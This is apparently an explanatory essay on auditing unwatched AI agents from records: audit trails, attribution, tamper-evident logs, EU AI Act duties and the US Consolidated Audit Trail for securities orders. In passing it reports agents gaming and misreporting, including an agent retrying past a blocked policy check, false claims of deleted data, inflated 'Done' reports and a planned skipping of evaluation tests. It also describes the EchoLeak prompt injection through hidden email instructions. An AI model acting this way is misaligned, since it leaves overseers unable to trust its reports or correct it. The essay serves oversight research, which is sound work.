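# Auditing unwatched AI agents after the fact: trading, infrastructure, ad auctions, negotiations and social feeds compared

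## What an audit can do when nobody watched the action

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, running commands, changing files and spending money. Most current agents consist of a language model, which produces text, and scaffolding, the ordinary program code around it. The scaffolding turns some of that text into tool calls (requests to an email server, a database or a shop, for example) and feeds the results back to the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) identifies a risk that sets agents apart from other AI systems. With no human in the loop, an agent can take several consequential steps in quick succession, and the effects can occur before anyone notices.

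An unwatched agent is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects while no person reviews them as they happen. The same agent may be watched in the morning, when an employee approves each email, and unwatched at night. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents access to email, chat and a command line in a live laboratory for two weeks, and found that most of the seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, who might restart a failed job or tell the agent to check its mail. But a person who restarts a job may not read what the agent does next.

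In real-time monitoring, people check an agent's actions as they occur, early enough to stop them. In an after-the-fact audit, an auditor reconstructs past actions from records, judges them against a rule and assigns responsibility. The auditor works from the audit trail, which is a time-ordered set of records. The record holder is the party that keeps the audit trail and decides who may read it.

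Monitoring does not require keeping records. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete an abusive message immediately without storing the chat. When they wrote, some cloud providers sold language models to business customers with live abuse checks and no logs. So a closely monitored agent may leave no records to audit. Monitoring also catches only what a checker can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a clear rule or a spending cap. Bias in an agent that screens job applicants may become visible only after many decisions.

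*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) responds to the fair objection that stopping a harm is better than explaining it. The paper argues that somebody still has to account for the actions a monitor allowed and for the cases where a person overrode it, and that a checkpoint that blocks actions can also write the audit trail. This seems right, though it makes auditing secondary to prevention, used for actions that monitoring let through and for agents that nobody monitored.

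### One email, from action to remedy

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's agent emails a file of new customers every night, with their names, home addresses and purchases, to the printing firm that posts the retailer's quarterly catalogue. One Monday the email bounces. The agent searches the company's contacts, finds a firm with a nearly identical name, sends the file there and saves the address for next time. The case has five stages, from this email to any repair of the damage: action, record, detection, reconstruction and remedy.

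*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logs that reveal tampering, counts any discrete step as an action, including a tool call, an approval or a handover to another agent, but places the harm in the sequence of steps. In the retailer's case, searching the contacts is harmless, and so is emailing the customer file, which the agent does every night. The disclosure happens because the agent searches the contacts, matches the wrong one and then sends the file. A monitoring rule that held back files addressed to a new recipient would have prevented the disclosure at this stage. Without such a rule, the later stages can only limit the damage.

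*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents have an advantage over human staff in record-keeping, because developers can design them to produce detailed records of their activities automatically. But the entries need the right contents. If the retailer's log contains "email sent, 23:40" but neither the recipient nor the attachment, nobody can reconstruct the action. Nian and colleagues show how such gaps affect an audit. An auditor who checks the log against the rule that customer data may go only to approved firms can reach one of three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the rule is undecidable because the record lacks a field needed to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a required field is missing from every relevant entry, the rule stays undecidable however many events the log contains.

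Missing steps also make an audit less reliable. Nian and colleagues use a case close to the retailer's, in which a company's agent emails customer information to someone who should not have it. In one variant, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent tries again with different content, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who can see only the database query and the final email cannot tell a clean run from one that worked around the check. Fuller logs add a risk of their own, because an archive of every attachment is a second copy of the customer file that someone can leak.

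The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment someone able to respond learns of the harm. An employee at the wrong firm might write back on Tuesday morning. If she deletes the message as junk instead, the retailer may not learn of the mistake until the printing company asks for the missing addresses at the end of the quarter. By then the agent will have sent a file every night. The retailer's log contained the wrong recipient's address from the start, but nobody was reading it.

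Evidence can also be deleted during a long delay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If the retailer had relied on its supplier's copy, the records from the first weeks would have been gone before the printer called.

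In the reconstruction, an auditor puts the entries in order, compares them with the rule and attempts attribution, which means tying the action to the agent that took it and to the person or firm answerable for the agent. Finding the cause is a large part of this. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent: its training, its standing instructions, its scaffolding. Perhaps the retailer's scaffolding passed only the top search result to the model.
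- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent met. Perhaps the printer's new address was missing from the contacts.
- Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose or acted. The phrase implies nothing about a mind. Perhaps the model had both firms in front of it and picked the wrong one.

Any of these could produce the same email, and each calls for a different repair. Outside investigators do run into this problem. Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what happened, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or identified them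 as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces to find out.

When attribution fails, people tend to blame whatever component is visible. Nian and colleagues describe a log that contains one agent's request to an outside service but no sign that a second agent had set the task. They also built a partial fallback for missing logs and report tests of it. The method embeds a statistical signal in the text agents produce, so that an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. Somebody has to switch it on before the incident, and it cannot establish whether an agent broke a rule.

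The remedy is what people do about the audit's findings. The retailer deletes the saved address, asks the firm that received the files by mistake to destroy them, warns its customers and pays those who have a claim. If it does none of this, the customers are no better off, even if the audit is accurate. Someone also has to check the remedy, particularly if an agent carries it out. In a laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported deleting confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible.

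### What the agent did and its own account of why

If someone had asked the retailer's agent on Tuesday what it did, it might well have answered that it sent the file to the printer at an updated address. An auditor needs to keep that answer separate from the log entry that shows the recipient's address.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish an agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its closing report to the user. The model writes the plan and the report, while the scaffolding records the log as the calls happen. Comparing the three across a large public collection of real programming sessions, they found that reports referred to only a small part of what the agents had done, and that a reader with only the report could recover little of the log. Much of this omission is innocent, since a report that listed every file the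 agent opened would be useless. They also found that the further an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, which is more awkward for an auditor.

They also tried to measure how often the reports were false, using a language model as the judge. They drew no conclusion from the result because a check by hand had shown that the judge accepted far more of the agents' claims than a human reader of the same logs did. A second model used as an auditor could be too lenient in the same way.

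An agent's report can mislead even when it rests on real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed its tests, uploaded its changes to a different place from the one the client's request was tracking, and reported "Done". This is the same kind of failure as the retailer's. A report can also mislead without any intention to deceive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) looks for false claims from agents that nobody has pressed or told to lie, and checks the claims against the agents' own tool records. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now list false or inflated claims of success among the behaviours they look for in their models.

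Auditors can still learn something by questioning the agent. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked the same observer identical questions about a task, once with only the agent's reports and once with the full execution record, and found a wide gap between the two sets of answers. But asking the agent directly brought out far more than its routine reports had. Most of this evidence comes from programming, and agents that buy or bargain may report differently.

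Accounts of why an agent acted are weaker evidence than accounts of what it did. Many agents write out a chain of thought, text in which the model works towards its next step. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests, but they caution that such text does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. An auditor can use the chain of thought as a lead and then look for the tool call that confirms it.

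A log that an agent writes, or can rewrite, is the same kind of evidence as the agent's own reports, whatever the file is called. For example, the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept "daily logs" as part of their memory and could modify the files in their own workspace.

### Four ways a late audit reduces harm

An audit cannot unsend Monday's email, but it can still stop ongoing harm, support reversal or compensation, prevent repeats, and deter the people who run the agent.

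Stopping harm is the most direct of these, and it works only if the harm is continuing. The retailer's agent sends a new file every night, so an audit on Tuesday protects every customer who signs up afterwards. If the agent had sent a single file and never used the address again, there would be nothing left to stop, however soon the audit came.

The recoverable share of a harm is the part that people can reverse or compensate for once they find it. A bank can return a mistaken payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a home address, and the retailer has only the other firm's word that it destroyed the files. Money can make up for some of the harm that can't be reversed, provided the audit trail shows which customers were in which file and who owes them.

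To prevent a failure from recurring, the auditor has to find the right cause. Ezell and colleagues take their model from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators study accidents and near-misses so that operators can correct what led to them. Correcting a fault in the retailer's contact list protects only that retailer, but if the fault was in the scaffolding, the supplier's correction protects every firm that uses the same product, so system factors are worth tracing. Chan and colleagues add that analysts who find a new kind of failure in the logs can write a monitoring rule for it, and real-time monitoring may then stop the next case. An audit does less to prevent future failures when the original was a rare accident, or when the firm has already replaced the agent with one that fails differently.

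Audits can deter the people responsible for an agent. A manager who expects an auditor to trace a leak back to her department has a reason to restrict what the agent may send. The support for this is mostly analogy. Chan and colleagues point to employers who review their staff and shareholders who commission financial audits, and argue that visibility can likewise shape the incentives around agents and trigger enforcement. They do not measure the effect. Audits could also have the opposite effect, because a record holder who expects to be penalized for what the log contains has a motive to log less.

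How much each of the four achieves depends on the domain. Domains differ in detection delay, recoverable share and exposure, which is the expected harm from agent failures given how often they occur and how much harm each does. Any estimate of the harm an audit removes has to start from those quantities. Domains differ just as much in their records, and an audit scorecard can show how with seven questions, ranging from whether anyone has a duty to keep a record to whether there is a rule to check it against. Securities trading and cloud and industrial infrastructure indicate how far an audit can get with good records, because law or routine practice already produces detailed ones there. Ad auctions, private negotiations and social feeds are useful as contrasts because their records are scattered, split between the parties or closed to outsiders, so an outside auditor cannot count on a usable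 one.

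## How to judge whether a domain's records can support an audit

An auditor can assess a new domain's records by asking the seven questions of the audit scorecard and scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Four of the questions come from Nian and colleagues, who break a sound audit finding into five parts, each of which depends on a property of the record: what happened (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied with a rule (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution) and how far an auditor can trust the evidence (evidence integrity). The scorecard merges the first two properties into one question about coverage and turns the other three into questions about the rule, attribution and resistance to alteration.

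The questions about the duty to record, the record holder, and access and retention concern the institutions around the record. They need separate treatment because Nian and colleagues' measures apply to a log the auditor already has, and in some domains getting the log is the hardest part.

### Settling the claim before scoring

Nobody can check a claim such as "our agent is safe" as it stands. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a sequel to Nian and colleagues' paper, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim must name four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The checkable version is that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved a permission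 that covered it. This is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch.

One authenticated breach is enough to contradict a claim of compliance, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. If the evidence establishes neither a breach nor full compliance, the auditor can't decide whether the claim is true.

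The scorer should also say who the auditor is. The scores below are for an outside auditor, such as a regulator or an injured customer, because a firm's own staff can usually open its logs.

### The seven questions

| Question | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Scores 2 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | Nobody has to keep a record | A policy, contract or general law calls for records without naming their contents | A binding rule names the actions and fields, and somebody enforces it |
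| Record holder | The agent writes its own record and the operator keeps it | The operator keeps the record, but a component separate from the agent writes it | A party other than the operator writes and keeps its own record |
| Attribution | The record shows only an account that people and software share | The record identifies the agent, but not who set the task | The record identifies the agent, the answerable person or firm, and every handover between them |
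| Coverage | Relevant actions, or the details that gave them their effect, are missing | Actions and details are present, but retries, blocked attempts or approvals are missing, or nobody can test for gaps | Actions, details and surrounding steps are present, and a second record confirms that none is missing |
| Access and retention | The auditor cannot get the record, or it is usually gone before a harm comes to light | Access depends on the holder's consent, or the record outlasts only short detection delays | The auditor has a right to the record, and it outlasts the usual detection delay |
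| Resistance to alteration | The holder can change entries without trace | The log exposes simple edits, but the holder controls every copy | The entries carry signatures, and another party holds a fingerprint or copy of the log |
| A rule to check against | No written rule existed at the time | A written rule exists, but it turns on judgement or on a field that the record lacks | A dated rule exists, and the record holds every field needed to decide it |

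A score needs evidence behind it, and for each question there is a plausible answer that does not settle the matter.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | The legal provision, contract clause or policy, with the fields it names | Citing a rule that only requires a system to be capable of logging |
| Record holder | A list of who writes, stores, exports and can edit each record | Counting two copies of one log as two records |
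| Attribution | A walk-through from one action's effect back to the person who set the task | Naming the account the agent used |
| Coverage | The results of searching the log for a sample of actions known from elsewhere | Giving the number of events in the log |
| Access and retention | An entry as old as the longest likely detection delay, which the holder must produce on request | Quoting the retention policy |
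| Resistance to alteration | A fresh check of the log against a fingerprint from another party | Calling the log tamper-proof |
| A rule to check against | The text in force on the day, and a real entry that contains each field it needs | Supplying today's policy, or a principle such as "act responsibly" |

The scores are better kept separate than added up. Nian and colleagues require a record to pass a threshold on each of their main measures, because a perfect score for attribution cannot make up for a log that anyone can edit. They don't say where to set the thresholds, so the cut-offs in the scoring table are a matter of judgement.

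### What one missing field does

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability with two ratios. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary details recorded for those actions. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails, and an auditor needs the time, sender, recipient and attachment of each. If the log has an entry for every email but gives only the time, its coverage rate is 1 and its fidelity is 0.25, and the auditor can't reconstruct any of the emails from it.

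Their result about undecidable rules matters most when many rules depend on the same field. If a log omits recipients, every rule about recipients becomes undecidable. An auditor cannot tell whether customer files went only to approved firms, stayed inside the country, or kept going to a firm after its contract ended. A log can have this gap even when it conforms to a proposed standard. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS, a 2026 draft on agent authorization, include the action requested but not details such as the recipient.

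The result covers only rules that a machine could check from recorded facts. A rule scores 1 at most if checking it requires judging meaning, as with a rule that an agent must not disclose anything that could identify a customer. The methods Nian and colleagues describe cannot yet be used to determine from a log, however complete, whether an agent broke such a rule.

The context of an action can go missing too. Lifecycle coverage is the share of phases in a run, such as planning, approval or retry, that the auditor can see. A log that covers nine phases in ten might lack a single step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure how much content is missing. They measure attribution as the share of actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover, from the tool that carried out the action back to the person who asked for it.

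### Agent-side logs and domain-side records

To calculate a log's coverage rate, an auditor needs a count of everything the agent did, including anything the log lacks. That count has to come from another record.

The operator, the firm running the agent, keeps the agent-side log of instructions, tool calls, approvals and errors. An exchange, platform or counterparty keeps the domain-side record of the actions that reached it. An agent-side log can connect an action to the task behind it, but the operator may have left things out. A domain-side record contains the action as it arrived, often with no sign of whether a person or a program was responsible. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for services to write these records from the request they receive, regardless of what the agent reports having sent.

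An audit is stronger when the auditor can match the agent's log with the domain's records, and the auditor has to check each for entries missing from the other. An entry found only in the agent's log suggests that the action failed or never happened, while one found only in the domain's records means that the agent's log is incomplete. To forge a consistent story, somebody would have to change both sets of records, which different parties control.

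Zhao works through a constructed case with three records: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway that handles every external email. For one email, the permission server logged a user's approval of a recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery of that attachment to that recipient four seconds later. For another email, the agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway logged a delivery, but the permission server had no record of approval. With the agent's log alone, an auditor might have accepted the confirmation. The three records together show a breach, provided that the permission server's log is complete for the period. They do not show what the user understood or intended when the confirmation appeared.

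All three systems in that example belong to one firm, so the records are separate but not fully independent. Trade reporting rules put a domain-side record of securities orders outside the trading firm's control, but many other domains have no equivalent. Matching also misses any action that neither record captured. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across every role.

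### What hash chains and signatures prove

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and for practical purposes any change to the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine and computes each fingerprint from the previous one and the entry's sequence number and contents. If somebody edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

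Anyone who controls the whole log can edit entry 40 and then recompute every fingerprint after it. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only a copy of the latest fingerprint, kept elsewhere, would expose the edit. A hash chain that only the operator holds therefore scores 1. Keeping an outside copy can be practical even for a large log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work on tamper-evident logs in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

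A digital signature on a log entry lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching secret key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. A signature added to an old log can't show whether somebody altered the log before it was signed.

Neither technique shows that the log is complete or that its entries are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder, and an event that never reaches it leaves no broken link in the hash chain. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, warn that text from an attacker can distort an agent's logs. A hash chain would preserve the distorted entry unchanged.

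Keeping signed logs seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole interception, and the paper gives no separate figure for signing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) puts hashing and signing at about 2 milliseconds per record. Both figures come from people measuring their own designs. Nian and colleagues also looked only at open-source systems and did not run a complete audit on a deployed one. Still, on this evidence, delay is a poor reason for not keeping signed logs, though storage, staff time and privacy may be better ones.

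Good logs matter because the fallback, identifying agents by a statistical signal hidden in their text, is weak. In controlled groups of four to six agents, Nian and colleagues' method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. When they removed all agent identifiers, a separate measure of attribution was only 21 to 25 per cent, although the alternatives they tried reached about 4 per cent at best.

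### Proposals for a common format

Experts agree more widely on the need for audit trails than on their form. An international statement of AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Practical proposals are at an early stage, and several are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. A draft expires after at most six months and creates no legal duty, even where it uses the word "must".

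Sharif's draft, from a single company, defines a log format in which each entry records the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before or after the action. An entry written afterwards cannot prove that a check took place beforehand. For high-risk systems, Sharif would require one entry for the authorization and another for the result. The draft also recommends an independent recorder for agents with a verified identity.

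Sharif's format protects privacy by replacing the details of each tool call with a fingerprint. Auditors can confirm a suspected email if they obtain its exact contents from somewhere else, but they cannot read the recipient from the log. Unless the operator stores the original details separately, auditors cannot determine whether an agent followed rules about recipients.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz deal with actions that cross from one organisation to another. When an agent calls an outside service, its request would carry an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the preceding event, the names of the agent and the person it acts for, and the permissions in force. This audit context could travel in the access token (the digital pass the agent presents) or in the web request's headers. The service would copy the identifiers into its own record. If the agent handed part of the task to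 a second agent, the second agent would add its own name to the context and pass it on. Each organisation would keep its own records, and an auditor could later join them through the shared identifier.

The same identifier would reveal to outside services who took part in a task and roughly how large it was. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that an organisation replace the chain of names at its boundary with a code that only the originating side can translate. This protects privacy but makes the auditor depend on the originating organisation again. Their draft is a first version and expires on 19 November 2026 unless they renew it.

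AIMS is further along in the standards process, since an IETF working group has taken it up. According to Zhao, it requires tamper-evident audit records and does not count a confirmation in an agent's interface as authorization on its own. Each deployment supplies the policy that an auditor would check the records against.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This is a design requirement, and as Zhao notes, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. In the Act's 2024 text, Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other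 law provides otherwise. Six months would cover the retailer's quarter-long delay, but not a harm that takes a year to surface. The articles score 1 for the duty to record because they leave most of a log's contents open.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Zhao gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Sharif's draft is dated August 2026 but still uses the old date.

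Four of the five domains compared here fall largely outside Annex III as the EU adopted it in 2024:

- Securities trading is not on the list, although credit scoring of individuals is.
- Ad auctions are not on it either, but systems for targeting job advertisements are.
- Private negotiations are outside unless the agent does something listed separately, such as deciding the terms of somebody's employment.
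- Social feeds are outside, but a system intended to influence how people vote may be covered.

The AI Act's high-risk list covers some infrastructure systems, namely safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that changes an ordinary company's cloud servers would usually not qualify. Firms with borderline cases should check the amended text. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

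### Scoring the retailer's email

Suppose company policy requires a log of outgoing mail at the retailer whose agent sent customer files to the wrong firm. The scaffolding writes the agent's name, the time, the recipient and the attachment's name to a database table. The retailer keeps the entries for a year, and its IT staff can edit the table. A customer's lawyer wants to know whether Monday's email broke the rule that customer data may go only to approved firms.

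Five of the questions score 1. The duty to record comes from company policy, because a mailing agent is not on the AI Act's list. The scaffolding writes the log, which is better than having the model write it, but the retailer holds it. The entries identify the agent but not the employee who set up the nightly task. They cover the email and its recipient, but not the earlier search of the contacts. The log is kept for a year, easily longer than the delay, but the lawyer needs the retailer's consent or a court order to see any of it.

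Resistance to alteration scores 0 because the table can be edited. The rule scores 2 if the purchasing department keeps dated versions of the approved list. If the list were simply the contacts the agent uses, the address it saved on Monday could make every later email look approved.

With these scores, the lawyer can probably prove the breach. The firm that received the files has its own copies of the emails, and if they match the retailer's log, it matters much less that the table can be edited. The cause is harder to establish because the log lacks the search results. The retailer could fix this by logging what each search returned. It could also raise the 0 to a 2 by signing its entries and sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every night.

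## Securities trading: a required record of every order

Software was trading shares without a person watching each order long before language models existed. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national market regulators, and its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception. An AI agent that trades shares therefore enters a market whose regulators have years of practice logging what software does.

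US regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database to which exchanges and brokers must report every order for listed shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required the exchanges to build it.

### One order on its way to the regulator

In a hypothetical case, a small investment fund lets an agent trade for it. At 10:15 on a Monday, with nobody watching, the agent sends the fund's broker an order to buy 5,000 shares in a listed company. The broker passes the order to a larger broker, which sends an order for 3,000 shares to one exchange and an order for 2,000 to another. The first order finds a seller immediately, but the second doesn't, and the agent cancels it eight seconds later.

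The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) explains that broker-dealers, the exchanges and FINRA, an industry-funded body that supervises brokers, must report to CAT. The fund reports nothing. Each firm that handled the order reports its own part, so the two brokers report receiving the order and sending it on, and the exchanges report its arrival, the trade and the cancellation.

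At this stage the reports are separate, and each firm has given the order its own identifier. CAT's operator joins the reports through what the plan calls a "daisy chain", linking the first broker's identifier to the second broker's, and the second broker's to those of the two exchanges. It then gives the whole set a single CAT-Order-ID, which a regulator can use to pull up the order's lifecycle, from the first broker's desk to the trade and the cancellation.

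The timetable affects how soon regulators can detect a problem. For a trade on Monday, CAT's plan sets a deadline of noon on Tuesday for checking the reports and telling firms about errors. Firms then send corrections, and regulators get the final links at 8 a.m. the following Monday, the fifth trading day after the trade. Until recently, the operator also had to supply interim links by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. The SEC relaxed that duty in September 2025 and changed the plan by an order of 27 March 2026, so the operator now supplies interim links only when the SEC asks for them.

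Waiting a week for CAT data makes little difference to a fraud prosecution, but it makes CAT useless for stopping an agent that is misbehaving now, or a runaway program like the one that flooded the market with orders from the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The brokers' and exchanges' own controls have to stop those.

CAT is useful as evidence mainly because two firms report each handover of an order, so if one leaves it out, the other firm's report has no match. The fund can't hide the order by deleting its agent's log.

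Some orders are exempt from linking. Options market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options, and since December 2024 the operator no longer has to link their quotes into lifecycles, though it still stores the quotes and checks them on arrival. The SEC's *Order Extending Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2026) also extended an exemption for some representative orders, which a broker sends to the market to fill its customers' orders. Where the exemption applies, an auditor may see the broker's order and the customer's order without a link between them.

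### How the flash crash led to CAT

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000. It also says the SEC took months to reconstruct what happened that day, largely because the agency lacked the data and tools.

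Brokers and FINRA had most of the data on orders, but nobody had it all in one place. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how these separate records developed. For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. An electronic version, still called the electronic blue sheets, replaced them in the late 1980s. A 1996 settlement required FINRA's predecessor to build an order audit trail for Nasdaq shares, and a 2000 settlement required a group of options exchanges to build another.

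To combine such sources, an investigator first translates them into a common format and then looks for key fields, which are shared details that identify the same order in two records. If the records share no key field, or only one too coarse to identify a single order, the investigator has to match orders by hand. Errors occur at each step, so an audit trail can fail even when every firm has kept good records.

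The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash that prompted it. It adopted the rule, known as Rule 613, in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges and FINRA did not declare the system complete until July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. By then FINRA had retired its older order trail, so CAT is now the only source that lets US regulators follow orders across markets.

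Better Markets cites three enforcement cases in which SEC staff used CAT. In the largest, the SEC accused an employee of an asset manager of tipping off an associate, who then traded ahead of the firm's large orders and made at least $47 million. In a case closer to what an auditor of agents would face, the SEC charged Zachary Stevenson with spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to complete them. According to the SEC, he took a position in a thinly traded share, placed orders that moved the price in his favour, sold at a profit and cancelled the orders, sometimes using several brokers and accounts in other people's names.

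CAT includes the cancelled orders, which a record of completed trades would have missed, and the accounts at other brokers, which a single broker's log would have missed. Better Markets claims that the SEC couldn't have uncovered such misconduct without CAT, but the SEC statements it quotes show only that staff used the database. All the defendants were people, and none of these cases shows how quickly investigators could reconstruct another day like 6 May 2010.

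### What the record costs

In 2016 CAT's plan anticipated 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The actual total was 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the forecast. Costs rose less steeply than volume but still far beyond the estimate:

| Estimate or budget | Annual cost of the central system |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
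| First budget for 2025 | about $249 million |
| Budget for 2025 after two revisions | about $188 million |
| Budget for 2026 | about $156 million |

These figures exclude what brokers spend preparing their own reports. About $122 million of the revised 2025 budget was for cloud hosting. Cloud fees were $135 million in 2024, or about 88 cents per million events, down from about $1.25 in 2022. Recording one more order costs almost nothing, but it is expensive to store and link trillions of events, many of which no investigator will ever open.

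Options account for much of the growth. The SEC calculates that the median daily number of quotes on the public options feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The exchanges responded by cutting the links for options market makers' quotes, which saved about $30 million in the first year, more than they had expected. The cut was reasonable, but it left some of the most automated activity in the market with the least linked records. If AI agents add to the volume of orders, their records may face similar cuts.

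### What the cuts removed

The changes since late 2024 have made CAT cheaper, and each has a cost for an auditor.

| Change | When | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| No linking of options market makers' quotes | December 2024 | The ready-made lifecycle of each quote |
| No names, addresses or years of birth | Relief in February 2025 for US individuals, made permanent and widened in January 2026 | A direct way to identify the customer |
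| Interim links only if the SEC asks | Relief in September 2025, written into the plan in March 2026 | Routine access to linked orders the next day |
| Deletion of data older than three years | March 2026 | Older evidence |

Names were removed because of concerns about privacy and hacking, and because removing them saved an estimated $7 million to $9 million a year. The January 2026 order covers companies and authorized traders as well as individual customers. This matters for the fund's trading order because the authorized trader may be the employee who set up the agent and gave it access to the account.

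Regulators can still identify the customer, but they have to do more work, either by asking the broker or by using the electronic blue sheets. The blue sheets don't include orders or quotes, so they can't show who was behind the 2,000 shares that the agent cancelled. To find that out, an investigator would get the broker's identity from CAT and ask the broker whose account it was.

Better Markets objects that deleting names from CAT does little for privacy, since hackers can still target the banks and brokers that hold the same details. This is only partly convincing, because a central database of every investor's identity would be a more valuable target than any one broker's files, and a leak would expose everyone at once. But Better Markets is right that deleting names slows investigations while banks and brokers still hold the data.

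Its complaint about deletion is stronger. The limitation period for securities fraud is generally five years, so the central evidence can now be deleted while an investigator still has time to bring a case. An agent that gives each client a slightly worse price might go unnoticed for years. Brokers may still have copies of the records, but the investigator would again have to collect them from each firm.

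### Who should pay for CAT and run it

Under Rule 613, the exchanges and FINRA jointly own CAT, and an arm of FINRA operates it. SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and banks, objects in *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026) that the SEC benefits most from CAT and effectively decides what it must do, but pays none of the costs. Brokers, it says, pay 80 per cent or more and have no direct say in running it. SIFMA argues that the SEC therefore has no incentive to limit the system's size, and recommends that the SEC pay for CAT from its own budget and then take it over.

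FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the previous funding scheme, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The interim scheme splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

Better Markets thinks the concern about cost is overblown. It compares CAT's budget with the securities industry's pre-tax net income of over $75 billion in 2024, and with losses of more than $750 million in the fraud cases sentenced in US courts in 2025. It estimated those losses by multiplying the number of cases by the median loss. Neither comparison shows whether the money is well spent, because neither estimates how much of such losses CAT prevents or helps to recover. SIFMA's argument about incentives is stronger,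 and it applies to any audit trail that one party designs and another pays for.

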